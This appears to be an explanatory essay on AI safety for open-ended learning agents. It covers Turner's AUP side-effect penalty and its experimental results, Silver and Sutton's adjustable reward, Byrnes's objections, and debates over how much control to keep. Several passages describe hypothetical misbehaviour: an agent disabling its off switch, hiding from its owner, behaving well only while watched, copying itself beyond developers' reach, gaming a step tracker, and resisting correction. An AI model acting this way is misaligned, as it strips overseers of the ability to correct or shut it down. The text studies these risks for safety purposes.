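R(s, a) is the main reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under extra goal i if it took action a in state s and afterward pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent never pursues the extra goals and uses them only to measure what it could do.

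Suppose someone is about to lock away a key card that the delivery robot could take now but not a step later. The robot's three extra goals are to reach the ground floor, the second floor and the third floor. It could get 0.9, 0 and 0 points under these goals without the card, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with it. The average change is 0.5, so with λ at 1 the penalty for taking the card is 0.5. The robot takes the card if that lets it deliver a waiting parcel worth 1 point, but lets the person lock it away if the card would bring in only 0.2 points. Destroying a card it already held would carry the same penalty, because the penalty depends only on the size of each change, not its direction. But if the card were going to stay within reach, the penalty for taking it would be close to zero, because the robot could do nothing for a step and then take it.

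Turner penalises gains in an agent's ability to achieve things as well as losses, even though a more capable agent could be more useful, because people have to remain able to correct it. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, hiding from its owner would increase its ability compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it to hide.

The penalty is also closely related to the definition of power as the reward an agent could attain, averaged over many goals. The average size of the changes for individual goals is always at least as large as the change in the average. So if an action leaves the agent's average attainable reward higher than a step of doing nothing would, the penalty is at least λ times the difference. This holds whichever resource the increase came from, so a designer does not have to list cards, codes and passwords separately.

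### How well the penalty works

Turner tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In each, the agent could cause a side effect that its main reward did not penalize: pushing a crate into a corner it could not be moved out of, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent had 30 random extra goals, though in the crate world as few as five were enough. Turner also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

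| Version of the agent | Worlds in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP, planning with a model | None |
| AUP without planning | Off switch |
| AUP that penalises only losses | Off switch |
| AUP that compares with the starting situation | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP that compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Ordinary agent with no penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

The version without planning failed because its penalty is calculated only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. In Turner's example, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. The full version uses a model to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice, which shows that doing nothing leads to the agent being switched off. These agents had perfect models of tiny worlds, which an OaK agent would not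 have. Even the full version would barely penalise a robot for taking a key card that nobody was about to move, because the robot could still take it after the simulated wait.

In the off-switch world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best result was to accept being switched off and leave the task unfinished. AUP achieved this by making the penalty outweigh the task's reward, so a large enough reward would reverse the decision. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agents without planning never finished a task, because finishing ended the episode and they were penalized for losing the ability to do anything else. Turner suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

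Turner and colleagues then tried AUP in SafeLife, a video game based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places, and they measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. The only extra goal was the output of a network that had learned to compress the agent's view of the game into one number. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

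| SafeLife task | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent | Main reward compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

One meaningless goal worked surprisingly well. Turner suspects this is because destroying a pattern reduces what the agent could achieve under a wide range of goals, so the damage shows up under almost any one of them. Adding more extra goals did not help in SafeLife, and Turner could not fully explain why. The agent spent 1.1 million of its 5 million training steps preparing the penalty before it began learning the task with the penalty in place.

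These results are much better evidence about side effects than about power. SafeLife has no off switch and no resources to accumulate, so the case that AUP restrains an agent from gaining control depends on the formula and one small gridworld. Turner does not claim that the method reliably prevents power-seeking.

An OaK agent already estimates how well it could do on many subtasks, and those estimates could serve as the extra goals in AUP. But AUP compares two actions using what the agent knows at the time. A robot that has not yet learned what a password is for expects no gain from copying one, so it incurs no penalty. When it later learns to use passwords, the ones it already has make it more powerful, but AUP does not penalise this increase because it comes from learning.

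### A reward that adapts to its users

Silver and Sutton propose making the agent's main reward adjustable. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and surroundings. If the user asked to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user asked for help with Spanish, it might be based on exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use these reports to adjust which measurements it selected and how it combined them. The agent would learn its daily behaviour from the resulting reward.

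The proposal's main advantage is that nobody has to write a perfect reward at the start. People only have to notice that something is going wrong and object in time. If an agent began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They add that an AI may improve itself more slowly if it has to learn from the physical world, where a drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, and that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

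Byrnes agrees that correction by trial and error works today and will keep working for a while. Developers train an agent, switch it off if they dislike what it does, change the reward and try again. He objects that this may fail once agents plan well enough to expect it. Someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, and a good planner prepares for a likely correction in the same way. It might behave well while people are watching, gather resources, and copy itself to a computer the developers don't control. The developers would then see no cause for concern and would leave the reward unchanged.

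He also doubts that the upper level helps. Suppose the network can combine 100 signals in any proportions. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise. If every combination leads a capable agent to similar behavior, using feedback to choose among them does not produce a safe one. And if the reward is human approval, the agent can gain by pressuring people to approve.

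Whether an agent would resist correction depends largely on what it would count as a loss. Suppose it judges the future by its present reward function, and expects its behaviour to earn 10 points a day by that function without a correction but only 2 after one. Over 100 days it would lose 800 points, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. An agent like OaK instead learns its values from the rewards it receives, whichever function produced them. If it earned 10 points a day both before and after past corrections, it would have no reason to expect a loss from the next one. Developers could try to arrange this by raising other rewards whenever they removed one. But an agent that values the rewards it receives would have a reason to take control of whatever produces them.

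Byrnes's argument applies to capable planners, and Silver and Sutton would have to reply that feedback shapes the agent well before it becomes one. Neither side can cite a test on the kind of agent they have in mind. One feature of a lifelong learner favours Byrnes, which is that it can learn from its past corrections what triggers them, whereas an agent that developers retrain from scratch each time remembers none of them.

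AUP could make the adjustable reward safer, because Turner designed it for the same situation, in which designers keep correcting an agent's reward. Corrections help only if the agent has not already broken something irreplaceable or made itself impossible to correct. AUP would penalize the agent for doing either, as long as the agent could foresee the effect.

### How much control?

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between control and creativity with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share, which probably stops most discoveries. Nobody knows how to design a system between these extremes that brings the most benefit for the least risk. The designer of an open-ended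 system is like someone regulating an economy, who sets incentives but does not choose the products.

Ecoffet and colleagues also give a reason not to want perfect control. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, yet people use birth control and care about justice, art and understanding. The researchers argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from this departure from evolution's incentives, and that artificial agents outgrowing theirs may even be desirable. But people can approve of the values humans ended up with because they hold those values. Nothing ensures that an agent that outgrew its reward would arrive at values people would approve of.

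Sheth and colleagues want safety work to come before deployment. They argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. They would let open-ended systems that make art or play games explore freely, but would put tighter limits on those that control robots or laboratories until people can supervise them properly.

The SafeLife results suggest that the trade-off is less strict than this. The AUP agent earned more reward than the ordinary agent on two of the four tasks while causing fewer side effects. An agent that already behaved optimally could not gain reward from a restriction, but real agents are still learning, and a penalty can happen to guide them toward more reward. Each limit's effect on reward therefore needs to be measured, and nobody has yet done this for OaK.

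Sutton is less worried. He and his co-authors are confident in the Alberta Plan that more complex intelligence will be good for the world. They also give low priority to methods that depend on human assistance, because these usually don't improve as computers get faster. This description fits goal filters and most human feedback. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked, "are these AIs threatening us? They don't even exist yet." He suggested that people may be projecting the threat onto AIs because AIs are unfamiliar.

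People have often feared strangers without cause, and limits based on fear could prevent much useful learning. But Byrnes points out that Sutton reasons confidently about what future agents will be able to do, and that the same kind of reasoning applies to what they will want. Fear of strangers is also sometimes justified. Many Native Americans helped and allied with European settlers, who later broke their treaties with them.

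Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two choices, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. Developers could also build such agents while working out how to make them treat people well. Sutton has endorsed a similar position, writing with Silver that learning from experience will increase some safety risks and that a safe transition will surely require more research.
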